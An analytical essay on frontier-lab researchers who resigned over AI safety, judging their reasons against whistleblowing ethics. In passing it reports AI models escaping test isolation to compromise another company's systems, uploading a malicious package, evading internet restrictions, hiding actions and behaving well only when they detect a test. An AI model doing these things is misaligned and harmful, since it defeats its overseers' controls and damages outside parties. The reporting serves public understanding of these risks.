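# Whether Leaving an AI Lab over Safety Requires a Specific Harm, and How Such Resignations Are Judged

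## The resignation of Jacob Coxon and the questions it raised

Over the past few years, a number of researchers have resigned from frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models, and have said publicly that they left because the work is too dangerous. Such exits are not uncommon in the industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*), and most of the public criticism has fallen on OpenAI. Often the person leaving doesn't describe any harm they saw their employer do, but talks about where AI development as a whole is heading. Outsiders are then unsure how to judge the departure, and employees who share the worry have to work out what they must know, or be able to show, before they can rightly leave, say why, or blame the company.

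Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 most clearly raises the question of whether leaving an AI lab over safety requires a specific harm. He accused two labs of gambling with people's lives, and the next day said he had not seen the one he was leaving compromise safety to beat its competitors.

Coxon is a British mathematician, 27 years old when he resigned, who joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for people new to AI research. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he considered the more cautious of the two. He spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage that makes models more capable by training them on text, images and code, before later training shapes how they behave. Will DePue, a former colleague, described the job in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* as building the brain, which someone else then teaches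 how to behave. Well before Coxon resigned, a friend tried to talk him out of pretraining because the work could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed in it.

### What Coxon argued

Coxon announced his resignation on Tuesday 8 September in a thread of seven posts on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted the thread in full. In the first post, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence here means AI that is more capable than humans.

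The argument behind the accusation is roughly that AI systems will soon be better than people at hacking and research, and able to acquire real power and resources. Once they can do AI research well enough, they can design and train their own successors with little human involvement, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. Decades of research might then take months, as Coxon later put it in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Researchers do not yet know how to make such a system reliably do what its makers intend, a problem they call alignment. Many people building these systems know this and are afraid, he wrote, though they choose milder words for the press. They carry on because each lab expects somebody less careful to build them first.

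Coxon's warning was about future models. He told CNN that there was "no risk of extinction" at present and that the worst current models could do was perhaps to hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. But he told the Wall Street Journal that in the more aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and he told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity."

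Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. In his account, people at Anthropic had, but they went ahead because they believed that no one else would act responsibly and that the job therefore fell to them. This seems the harsher charge, since it describes people who see the danger and proceed. Yet in the WIRED interview, which Gonzales (2026) summarised in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Coxon thinks Anthropic's efforts are genuine, but also thinks that no company can responsibly develop AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He could therefore rank Anthropic above OpenAI and still write that neither company was acting responsibly.

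Coxon's thread put the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company reasons that if the race will happen anyway, it is better to have a careful lab at the front. Coxon answered that trying to solve alignment at speed, while the dangerous systems are arriving, would require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, and that a private company should not be making that bet. He thought there was a better path and said he was optimistic about coordination. His evidence was the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI models under internal test got round their isolation controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He thought "warning shots" of this kind had made agreements between American labs more viable. But he also wrote that he did not feel the world was on track to prevent a global race. His case against Anthropic depends most on the existence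 of a better path, which is also the premise he did least to support in the thread, although the leaders of rival labs did agree within days that it was time to slow down.

Coxon's appeal to other researchers was milder than the rest of the thread might suggest. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He did not tell them to resign, and they could do everything he asked while keeping their jobs.

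Coxon said little about remedies. In the thread he mentioned agreements between American labs on how fast to go, and said that preventing a global race may require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." He suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI might start with joint restrictions on recursive self-improvement, with wider international agreements to follow. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that he had failed to answer the most essential question, which was what people are supposed to do about it. That complaint is too strong, since Coxon did name measures for labs and a choice for researchers. It is fairer with respect to ordinary readers, because the post, which had drawn over 150 million views in two days, gave them nothing to do. By November his answer was shorter. He told the news agency AFP that Anthropic should refuse to undertake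 recursive self-improvement and that only political action would slow the companies down.

Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, told the news site Axios on 9 September that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He was worried about what would follow. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or skip steps in overseeing the models. He also told WIRED that he did not believe Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time. The closest he came to describing an existing fault at the company was saying that he sometimes sensed an excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

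Coxon's admission that he saw no shortcuts is modest evidence that there were none, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months and a pretraining researcher would not necessarily see a shortcut taken in, say, the testing of a model before release. The admission does make clear that his accusation rests on a prediction about how companies behave under competitive pressure and a judgement that they should not have put themselves under it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gives the fairest short summary, which is that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it but did not call it fake.

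### Leaving, explaining and accusing

Coxon did at least three things: he left, he gave his reasons in public, and he accused his employer and his former employer of acting wrongly. Much of the commentary treats these as a single act to admire or deplore. They can need quite different justifications, though, and an invented case shows why.

A researcher on a pretraining team might come to believe that the work may end in disaster, give notice and hand over her projects without telling anyone why. Even if she is badly mistaken about the danger, it is hard to find anybody she has wronged, because people may leave a job for weak reasons or for no reason at all. If leaving needs a justification here, her sincere judgement seems to be enough.

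Suppose she also writes a post saying she left because she thinks nobody will be able to control the systems her team is going to build. Readers will give her words extra weight because of where she worked, so she has a duty to give them her real reason and not to suggest that she saw more than she did. She can meet that duty without having any misconduct to report.

Suppose instead that she writes that her manager skipped a safety test the company had promised to run before releasing a model. That claim could end the manager's career. If it is false, she has harmed him, even if she was sincere and right about AI in general. She therefore needs evidence for that specific claim, and she should probably consider whether he has an answer to it.

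Coxon seems to have decided to leave before he decided to explain why publicly. International Business Times reports that he first thought "I can't be part of this anymore" and later concluded that the resignation itself could be useful. Publishing his reasons made it a resignation in protest, which means leaving a post and publicly giving disagreement with the employer as the reason. Much of his thread explains why he left, but when he writes "Neither company is acting responsibly," he also judges two named organisations and, by implication, the people who run them. A reader could think he was right to leave and to say why, and still think this claim needed more support than he gave.

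### Harm, wrong and risk

How much Coxon needed to show depends on what kind of claim he was making. Asking whether a departure "requires a specific harm" obscures this, because harm and wrongdoing can each occur without the other, and a danger can exist without either.

A specific harm is identifiable damage that has already been done to someone. The labs were responsible for some such harms in the summer of 2026. Gonzales recounts that staff mistakenly left a cybersecurity exercise connected to the open internet, that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while attempting the exercise, and that the package ended up on 15 third-party systems.

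A specific wrong is a particular act, decision or broken commitment that can be checked, whether or not it has done damage yet. Anthropic's safety framework is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In February 2026 the company removed from it a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. People disagree about whether that was wrong. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic defended the change by arguing that a lab that pauses alone hands the industry to less cautious rivals. But anyone can compare the old text with the new, and critics of the change don't have to show that it has hurt anybody.

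A general risk is a danger said to come from the whole course of development rather than from one act or decision. Coxon's central claim is of this kind. The danger he described would come from several companies pushing one another towards machines that none of them can control, and it could arise even if every company kept its promises. He could have built his case on Anthropic's hacking incidents or on the missing pledge, but the thread mentions neither. It does mention the Hugging Face attack, though as a reason to think labs might now cooperate rather than as an accusation. That attack took place at OpenAI after he had left for Anthropic, so he did not witness it.

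A lab accused of skipping a test can produce the test, but it has no record that could answer the charge that its entire undertaking is a reckless gamble. That is one reason to be uneasy about accusations of this type. But entering the race is also a decision, and nobody disputes that Anthropic has made it. Two senior colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed much of what Coxon said about the danger. People still dispute how large the risk is and whether the alternatives are worse, and demanding that Coxon prove misconduct does not really address either question.

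Coxon's position has since become slightly more specific. In November he accused Anthropic of planning to begin recursive self-improvement as early as 2027. That claim concerns one company's choice and will eventually prove true or false, but whether the choice would be wrong is again in dispute.

### Why "whistleblower" fits only in part

The Axios headline called Coxon a whistleblower, and both supporters and critics have used the word. Coxon rejects it. Hindustan Times reports that, in his view, he was saying in public what AI researchers say to each other in private, not revealing company secrets.

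Whistleblowing is the disclosure, by a present or former member of an organisation, of wrongdoing or danger that outsiders could not otherwise know of. Coxon was a member and spoke about a danger, but he disclosed little. He published no document, and the danger itself was no secret: Anthropic told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged the risks of advanced AI as well as the benefits. He did report how people inside talk, which an outsider could not easily have learned. He said that executives who sound measured in the press confess to fear in private, and that "endgame" and "crunch time" are ordinary words at Anthropic. This bears on how seriously to take the labs' public assurances, but it describes people's beliefs rather than the conduct that whistleblowing in the familiar sense exposes.

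The label matters because it changes what an audience expects. People who hear Coxon called a whistleblower expect him to reveal hidden wrongdoing, so his remark to Axios sounds like he is backing down. If they hear instead that he resigned in protest, they expect a serious disagreement and can take the remark as an explanation of what it was about.

The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses open to people who think their organisation is failing, which he called exit (leaving) and voice (objecting in order to change it). Coxon used his exit to make his objections heard, then urged people who had not left to speak up too.

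People hold three views on whether he was right to do so. Some think a person may leave for any sincere reason, but that anyone who makes a public accusation must point to a specific wrong that others can check. Others think that taking part in an unacceptable risk to people who never agreed to bear it is reason enough to leave, even if no one has been harmed yet and the company has broken no promise. A third group thinks employees who disagree with their lab's decisions about risk should stay and object, because the lab will make those decisions without them if they leave.

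## The reasons other departing researchers have given

Coxon's resignation was fairly typical, though it may look unusually abstract. Of ten other people who publicly explained why they left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google between 2023 and 2026, six did not cite wrongdoing by their own employer. Two pointed to an identifiable decision or change of policy, and the other two did so only in part.

The ten researchers gave roughly five kinds of reasons for leaving: a decision the company made, a commitment it broke, a poor safety culture, the direction of the whole industry, and doubt that the company's existence does any good. Most gave more than one, so this section orders the researchers by the reason each emphasized most.

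### Decisions and commitments

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left in February 2026 over the company's public decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, and Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes its main argument. She wrote that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, their relationships and their religious beliefs, and that advertising built on an archive of these disclosures could manipulate them in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand.

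Hitzig did not claim that the advertising had manipulated anyone, so if the decision was wrong, she had identified a specific wrong but not a specific harm. Readers could start testing her case with a 2024 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called advertising a "last resort." The decision was probably not her only reason for leaving, since she wrote that it confirmed a "slow realization" that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

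Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 over priorities and resources. He and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his charge that safety had come second to products. Leike also said that his team had been "struggling for compute," meaning it could not get enough time on the company's chips. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) compares this complaint with OpenAI's public pledge to give 20 percent of its computing to the team's problem.

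Leike's complaint that the team ran short of computing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI broke its pledge. The company could have left the team short and still kept its promise, for instance if most of the computing was to come in later years. Although the pledge was numerical, outsiders could not check it, because only OpenAI could see how it had divided up its chips. Leike went on to join Anthropic, so he evidently did not think that all work at frontier labs was wrong.

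### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma left Anthropic in the same week that Hitzig left OpenAI, and his reason is the hardest of the ten to classify. He had been at the company since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the team was new, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. His work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), so he was as well placed as anyone to see a safeguard fail.

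Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* quotes his letter to colleagues at length. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He came closest to accusing Anthropic when he wrote about how hard it is to let values govern actions. He said he had seen this in himself, in society, and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most."

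People can feel pressure to set something aside without doing so, and Sharma did not say what anyone had given up. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) made his remark sound more pointed than it was by presenting it as a statement about pressure on the safety team and leaving out that he had seen the same failing in himself.

Sharma did not mention either of two developments at Anthropic that could be taken for a specific wrong behind his letter. Both became public after he wrote it. That same week, Tech Brew (2026) noted that Anthropic's safety report on its latest model had found an "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse," including support for developing chemical weapons. Later in the month, Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development. It would be a mistake to treat either as an accusation Sharma made. His letter fits loosely under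 safety culture, and he said he hoped to take a degree in poetry.

### David Robinson and ordinary safety practice

Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026, made a far more detailed case about culture. Much of it would still apply even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the safety team's transparency work. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. He also oversaw the safety reports, called system cards, for 12 launches of frontier models, so few people probably knew better what the company was telling the public about its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi reprints long passages from Robinson's resignation essay in The Atlantic, adds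 that Robinson was the lead writer of the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

Robinson objected to OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment," which means releasing a model, finding out what goes wrong and improving the safeguards afterwards. He accepted that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his argument that the method "guarantees periodic failures." A company can tolerate such failures while each is small enough to repair. Robinson thought the models had become far more capable and dangerous in as little as six months, and that OpenAI could no longer count on repairing the damage.

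His evidence included two recent failures of OpenAI's controls: the Hugging Face attack and a case in which a model got around restrictions on its internet access. He blamed such failures on a culture of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints."

Robinson wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Their operators assume that somebody will eventually make a mistake, so they plan slowly and build in several layers of protection to keep one error from causing a disaster. For example, if three hypothetical safeguards each miss one failure in a hundred, independently of the others, all three will miss the same failure about once in a million. Robinson said that OpenAI and its competitors lack this kind of redundancy. He also thought a major loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should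 be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

The arithmetic holds only if the safeguards fail independently, and with AI they may not. A reactor can't detect an inspection, but Robinson warned that the latest models may recognise a safety test, behave well while it lasts and act differently in real use. Such a model might get past several safeguards in the same way, in which case another layer would help much less than calculated.

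This is probably why Robinson asked for two changes. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. As far as he knew, he had never had a colleague at OpenAI with experience of flying aircraft safely, running reactors or keeping the financial system stable. He also wanted new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is looking, and he wanted it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. On The Ezra Klein Show, he said that alignment is a science problem rather than an engineering problem, because more money and effort will not help people who "don't know how."

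One of these requests would delay a lab much more than the other. OpenAI could hire reactor engineers next month and keep its launch schedule unless the engineers objected to it. To wait for a science that does not yet exist, it would have to hold back more capable models for an unknown length of time. Robinson presented both requests as matters of safety practice, but waiting for new science comes close to the slowdown that Coxon wanted.

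thezvi records a disagreement about iterative deployment between a former and a current OpenAI employee. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at the company, regretted having helped to spread the idea. He wrote that companies should learn from experience what they can learn no other way, but that the phrase had become a justification for releasing models with flaws they already knew about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the method had been a massive success, and that if models are now too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment will be how the company found out. That may be a fair defence of past releases, but it does not answer Robinson's worry that the next lesson could be one nobody recovers from.

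According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That week it had shelved a planned launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which is some evidence that it does not always put its launch schedule ahead of safety. The reported reply did not address Robinson's claim about missing expertise. This is the easiest of his claims to check, since OpenAI would only have to name the people who have that expertise.

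Robinson cited specific failures, including one that had harmed an outside company, as evidence that OpenAI's way of working would keep producing more like them. Correcting any one of them would not have answered this accusation.

### The direction of the whole industry

The best-known early departure on this ground was Geoffrey Hinton's. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company, and added that Google had acted very responsibly.

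Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, who both worked on safety at Google DeepMind, posted similar reasons in September 2026, and DNA India (2026) prints the opening of each post. Engels said he had enjoyed the work and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He was concerned that several companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement before researchers know how to make it reliably safe. He cited reports of models working together, hacking organisations and hiding their actions. He conceded that none of these incidents was necessarily a major threat on its own, but thought they counted against letting such systems start improving themselves. He saw a real possibility of serious harm within five years.

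Chughtai wrote that he was "extremely concerned by the default trajectory of this technology." According to Kanchwala (2026) in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, Chughtai thought AI progress might be moving faster than alignment research. He cited the Hugging Face attack, which involved OpenAI's models and not Google's, as a glimpse of the future. He asked companies to slow down, be more open and coordinate with one another.

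Joe Benton (2026) gives the fullest first-hand statement of this reason in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would harm it too much. He said his argument was "not about one particular company," and attributed Anthropic's record of less severe incidents than OpenAI's partly to luck. He thought that even holding progress at its present pace could be a win, and that political will and legal cover were missing, since companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might face antitrust liability.

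Benton said all this led him to leave because the public cannot see inside the labs. A company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing, he argued, and people will not demand restraint over something they cannot see. He was therefore joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, where Engels had also gone. He wanted companies to report safety incidents and near-misses, disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement and submit to independent assessment. These requests gave ordinary readers something to demand, whereas Coxon had given them little to do.

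Engels, Chughtai and Benton had all worked on safety, and none of them said he left because his own work was making things worse. They seem to have concluded that they could do more good elsewhere. Someone who leaves for that reason does not need to show that the old employer did anything wrong, just as a doctor can move into public health without accusing a hospital of wrongdoing.

Robert O'Callahan's work, by contrast, did push AI forward. He improved chip design tools at Google DeepMind, where his team aimed to make AI much cheaper and faster. He objected to that specific aim, which was his team's ordinary work, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He called the pursuit of superintelligence "inherently irresponsible," according to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* (autumn 2026). He found it practically impossible to move to a Google project that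 would not accelerate AI. He admitted that his leaving would have a very small but nonzero effect. He also said that he had chosen the date because of a backpacking trip and that it had nothing to do with the other resignations.

### Doubt that the company's existence helps

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) questioned Anthropic's argument for having a careful lab at the frontier, an argument he had once believed. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, and published the letter on 26 November.

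Zarkesh accepted that his colleagues were sincere. He argued that when people believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and compromises on safety that keep it ahead become easier to justify. By his account, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to think that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable.

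He thought the same reasoning gave Anthropic a motive to think badly of its competitors, because its case for racing OpenAI would weaken if it trusted OpenAI more. He believed that Anthropic had sped up the race and that its hawkish views of its rivals and of China had hampered cooperation. He saw the same incentive in himself, and wrote that he did not realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left.

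Zarkesh gave two examples of competition weakening safety policies. One was the removal of the pledge to pause. The other was Anthropic's reversal of its decision to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company does not store what business customers send to its models. He did not explain why this was a safety matter, but presumably a company that keeps records can search them for misuse. Outsiders can check that both changes happened, but it is harder to show that competition caused them.

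Zarkesh also gave some of the best evidence against his own view. He credited Anthropic with bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. A company that could never accept the risk of falling behind would not have delayed that run. His larger claim, that Anthropic may have done more harm than good, requires a comparison with a world without the company, which nobody can observe. He wrote that Anthropic was in an extraordinary position to influence AI development for the better if its people would question some of the beliefs that had got it there, and he did not conclude that it should close.

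### How often they named a specific wrong

The table compares the ten researchers' reasons. An act counts as alleged only if the researcher offered it as a criticism of the employer they were leaving.

| Person | Role | Main ground | Checkable act alleged? | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitzig (OpenAI, February 2026) | Researcher | A decision | Yes: advertising in ChatGPT | Published her case in the New York Times |
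| Leike (OpenAI, May 2024) | Co-head of Superalignment | Priorities and resources, close to a broken commitment | In part: too little computing for his team | Joined Anthropic |
| Sharma (Anthropic, February 2026) | Head of safeguards research | Safety culture, loosely | No | Hoped to study poetry |
| Robinson (OpenAI, October 2026) | Led the writing of safety reports | Safety culture | In part: failed controls and missing expertise, as symptoms | Argued publicly for nuclear-style safeguards |
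| Hinton (Google, May 2023) | Senior AI researcher | Direction of the industry, and freedom to speak about it | No | Warned publicly about AI |
| Engels (Google DeepMind, August 2026) | Safety researcher | Direction of the industry | No | Joined METR |
| Chughtai (Google DeepMind, announced September 2026) | Safety researcher | Direction of the industry | No | Planned to help more people work on catastrophic risk |
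| Benton (Anthropic, August 2026) | Safety researcher | Direction of the industry | No: he cited incidents as signs of a shared danger | Was to join METR |
| O'Callahan (Google DeepMind, September 2026) | Engineer on chip-design tools | Direction of the industry, and his team's part in it | No | Planned to work on debugging tools |
| Zarkesh (Anthropic, August 2026) | Head of a research infrastructure team | Doubt that the company helps | Yes: two policy reversals | Talked to people across the industry, then wrote his letter |

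None of the ten said they left because an identifiable person had already been harmed, though Robinson came close in citing the Hugging Face attack. Most of the acts they named were already public when they spoke. The clearest inside information came from Leike, who described a shortage of computing power, and Robinson, who described whom OpenAI had not hired. Both men had run the work they were describing, which is a reason to take them seriously on those points.

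Of the six who alleged no misconduct, Hinton explicitly vouched for his employer and Coxon partly did. The others mostly made an argument that didn't depend on misconduct, so the lack of an allegation from them doesn't show that there was none.

### People missing from the comparison

These ten people all explained themselves in public, so their reasons may be a poor guide to why others left. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI quietly. According to Landymore, he sent colleagues an internal message before leaving that accused the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's effects. That charge is more specific than most of those the ten made, but he did not make it in a public resignation letter. If people with specific grievances tend to keep them private, perhaps for legal reasons, public statements will make specific wrongs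 look rarer than they are.

Readers can also make the opposite error of treating every departure as a safety protest. Fortune (2024) named several safety researchers who left OpenAI that year, based on the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague who thought the company was marginalising such people. Sutskever left at about the same time as Leike, but Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, cautions against describing his resignation as solely about safety. When he left, Sutskever said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

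Engels, Benton and Zarkesh all left before Coxon posted his thread and published their explanations afterwards. Benton said Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more. A count made in the first week of September would have missed their reasons, and others may still not have given theirs.

Resignation letters don't explain why a much larger group of people share these fears but keep their jobs. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, as Financial Express reported, and only a handful have since resigned in public. One researcher who has stayed at Anthropic told the New Yorker that he often wonders whether "maybe we should just stop," according to Tech Brew.

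## The view that a public accusation needs a specific wrong

Someone who holds this view can accept that Coxon was sincere and had every right to leave. They would object to his written claim that neither company was acting responsibly, because it blames people without naming a particular act they could defend.

### What a vague accusation does

*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear." Lorenz wanted specific instances of negligence "so that it can be corrected," and expected his generalities to produce more anxiety and then "terrible policy." Forlini wanted to know which projects somebody could shut down, which leaders should step down, and when executives had ignored a warning sign. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not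 blowing the whistle on either company and that his complaint was "broad ideas-based, not specific company wrongdoing."

Lorenz makes a good point about correction. A lab accused of skipping a test can run it, but a lab accused of "gambling with our lives" can respond only by stopping the work or convincing people that it isn't a gamble.

A vague charge can also be unfair to the people it might refer to. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes Coxon as writing, "I hear the same people express fear privately." He named nobody in that statement, so every executive at two companies comes under suspicion of playing down the danger in public, including any who have been candid. A charge against one named executive would hurt that person more, but it would spare the others and give the accused something to rebut.

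Two colleagues quickly supplied some of the support Coxon had left out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he believed there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said senior researchers often take the possibility of extreme danger seriously. Both statements appear in Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* (2026). They make it more believable that insiders are afraid, but they don't show that any executive misled the press.

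The claim that repeated alarms wear out the public has less support. Forlini began her article with "Another day, another doomsday AI post," which sounds weary. But she also thought Coxon's was the first AI warning to become truly mainstream, and a friend who reports on arts and culture asked her what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse."

Fortune (2026) compares the timing of several departures with public opinion on data centres. When Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, hardly anyone was tracking opposition to data centres. Sharma's letter appeared in February 2026, about when polls first found a majority opposed. By the time Coxon posted, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing.

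These polls are weak evidence of public concern about extinction, since 77 percent of respondents were worried about electricity rates. Still, if general warnings had been tiring the public, Coxon's should have attracted less attention than the earlier ones, but it attracted far more. The public could tire of them later if years pass without a disaster. Forlini thought the Hugging Face attack had helped his message spread by giving people a tangible example of AI going wrong. That is some evidence that specifics help, although this example came from an event and not from Coxon.

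### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test of when an employee may go public, and The Ethics Centre describes it as the standard framework in business ethics. He was writing about cases like the Ford Pinto, a car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle struck it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the test in De George's own words. De George offered it as a "rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations, who may go public with information about a product's safety if:

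1. the harm the product will do is "serious and considerable";
2. they have made their concerns known to their superiors;
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the corporation, including the board of directors.

De George thought that a moral obligation to go public requires two more things:

4. the engineer has documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that he is right and that company policy is wrong;
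5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

It makes sense to require more before telling somebody that they must speak. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), employers have demoted, bullied and fired whistleblowers, some of whom have gone to prison. It would be harsh to demand that sacrifice from a person who can't prove the case or is unlikely to prevent any harm. Michael Davis, a critic of De George, argues instead that the duty comes from the speaker's own complicity in the wrong.

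De George made documented evidence, roughly what Forlini meant by "receipts," a condition of having to speak, not of being allowed to. Coxon's critics tend to overlook this distinction. A critic who thinks Coxon should have kept quiet for lack of documents can't cite De George in support. De George's wording is also looser than people sometimes assume. He says workers may speak *if* they meet the first three conditions, which leaves open whether someone who misses one could have other sufficient grounds.

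### Coxon's statement under De George's test

Human extinction is a serious harm, but De George's phrase is "the harm that will be done by the product," and Coxon was warning about systems that don't exist yet. He had said himself that current models carry no risk of extinction. He had no finished product to point to, unlike an engineer worried about a Pinto, who could point to the fuel tank.

Two later versions of this condition suit his case better. *The De George Criteria*, which draws on a 1990 text by De George, requires a "substantial threat" of serious harm, so the harm need not be certain. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* includes harm that an organisation will do through its "product or policy." A policy of racing towards superintelligence could meet the condition before anyone has built it.

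Whether the threat is substantial depends on a forecast. It is substantial if Hubinger's figure is even roughly right, since few people would board an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing, but not if the true figure is close to zero. De George gives no way of deciding which is the case, perhaps because an engineer can test a fuel tank and report the result instead of relying on a forecast.

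Coxon's case seems weakest on whether he raised his concern inside the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reports an interview with him the day after he resigned, mentions no attempt to raise it with his managers or the board. If he made none, he failed to meet two of the three conditions for permission. Four months at Anthropic was also a short time in which to exhaust a large company's internal channels.

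The requirement fits his complaint awkwardly, though. An engineer who reports a weak fuel tank may be telling her managers something they don't know, but Coxon would have told Anthropic's managers nothing new by writing an internal memo. They already knew that superintelligence might be catastrophic. According to The Next Web, Hubinger replied to Coxon's thread that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, presumably for keeping such systems under control.

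But telling superiors also gives them a chance to answer an accusation before the public hears it. Coxon could have asked, for instance, what Anthropic would need to know about a model before letting it design its successor. He might have softened his accusation if the answer was good, and a bad answer would have given him something specific to report. This seems to me the fairest criticism of how he went about it.

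Coxon lacked the documented evidence that would have obliged him to speak. He did tell Axios that models "know when they're being tested," and that this was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. Other researchers can check that claim, but it is about how models behave and doesn't show that Anthropic's policy is wrong. It is hard to imagine a document that would show this, because even somebody who had read every email at the company would still have to judge how likely a disaster was and whether a world without Anthropic would be safer.

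Coxon also could not have had strong evidence that going public would prevent the harm. His hope that recent incidents had made labs more willing to cooperate falls well short of De George's standard. So De George would not have said that Coxon had a duty to go public. Whether Coxon was permitted to go public depends mostly on how much it matters that he apparently didn't complain internally.

### Bok on accusation and loyalty

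De George's conditions say nothing about what a speaker owes to the colleagues she accuses. The philosopher Sissela Bok paid more attention to them. Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation, "aiming to spotlight neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest." She thought this was often justified but that it involved dissent, accusation and a breach of loyalty to the employer, according to a student essay, OStatic's *Critical Issue Analysis Does Blowing The Whistle Violate Company Loyalty?*

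Dissent, accusation and breach of loyalty seem to need different defences. A researcher who dissents only has to disagree honestly, but one who accuses has to be fair to the people she blames, so she needs reasons for thinking that they in particular did wrong. The breach of loyalty is hardest on colleagues who spoke freely in front of her because they thought she was on their side.

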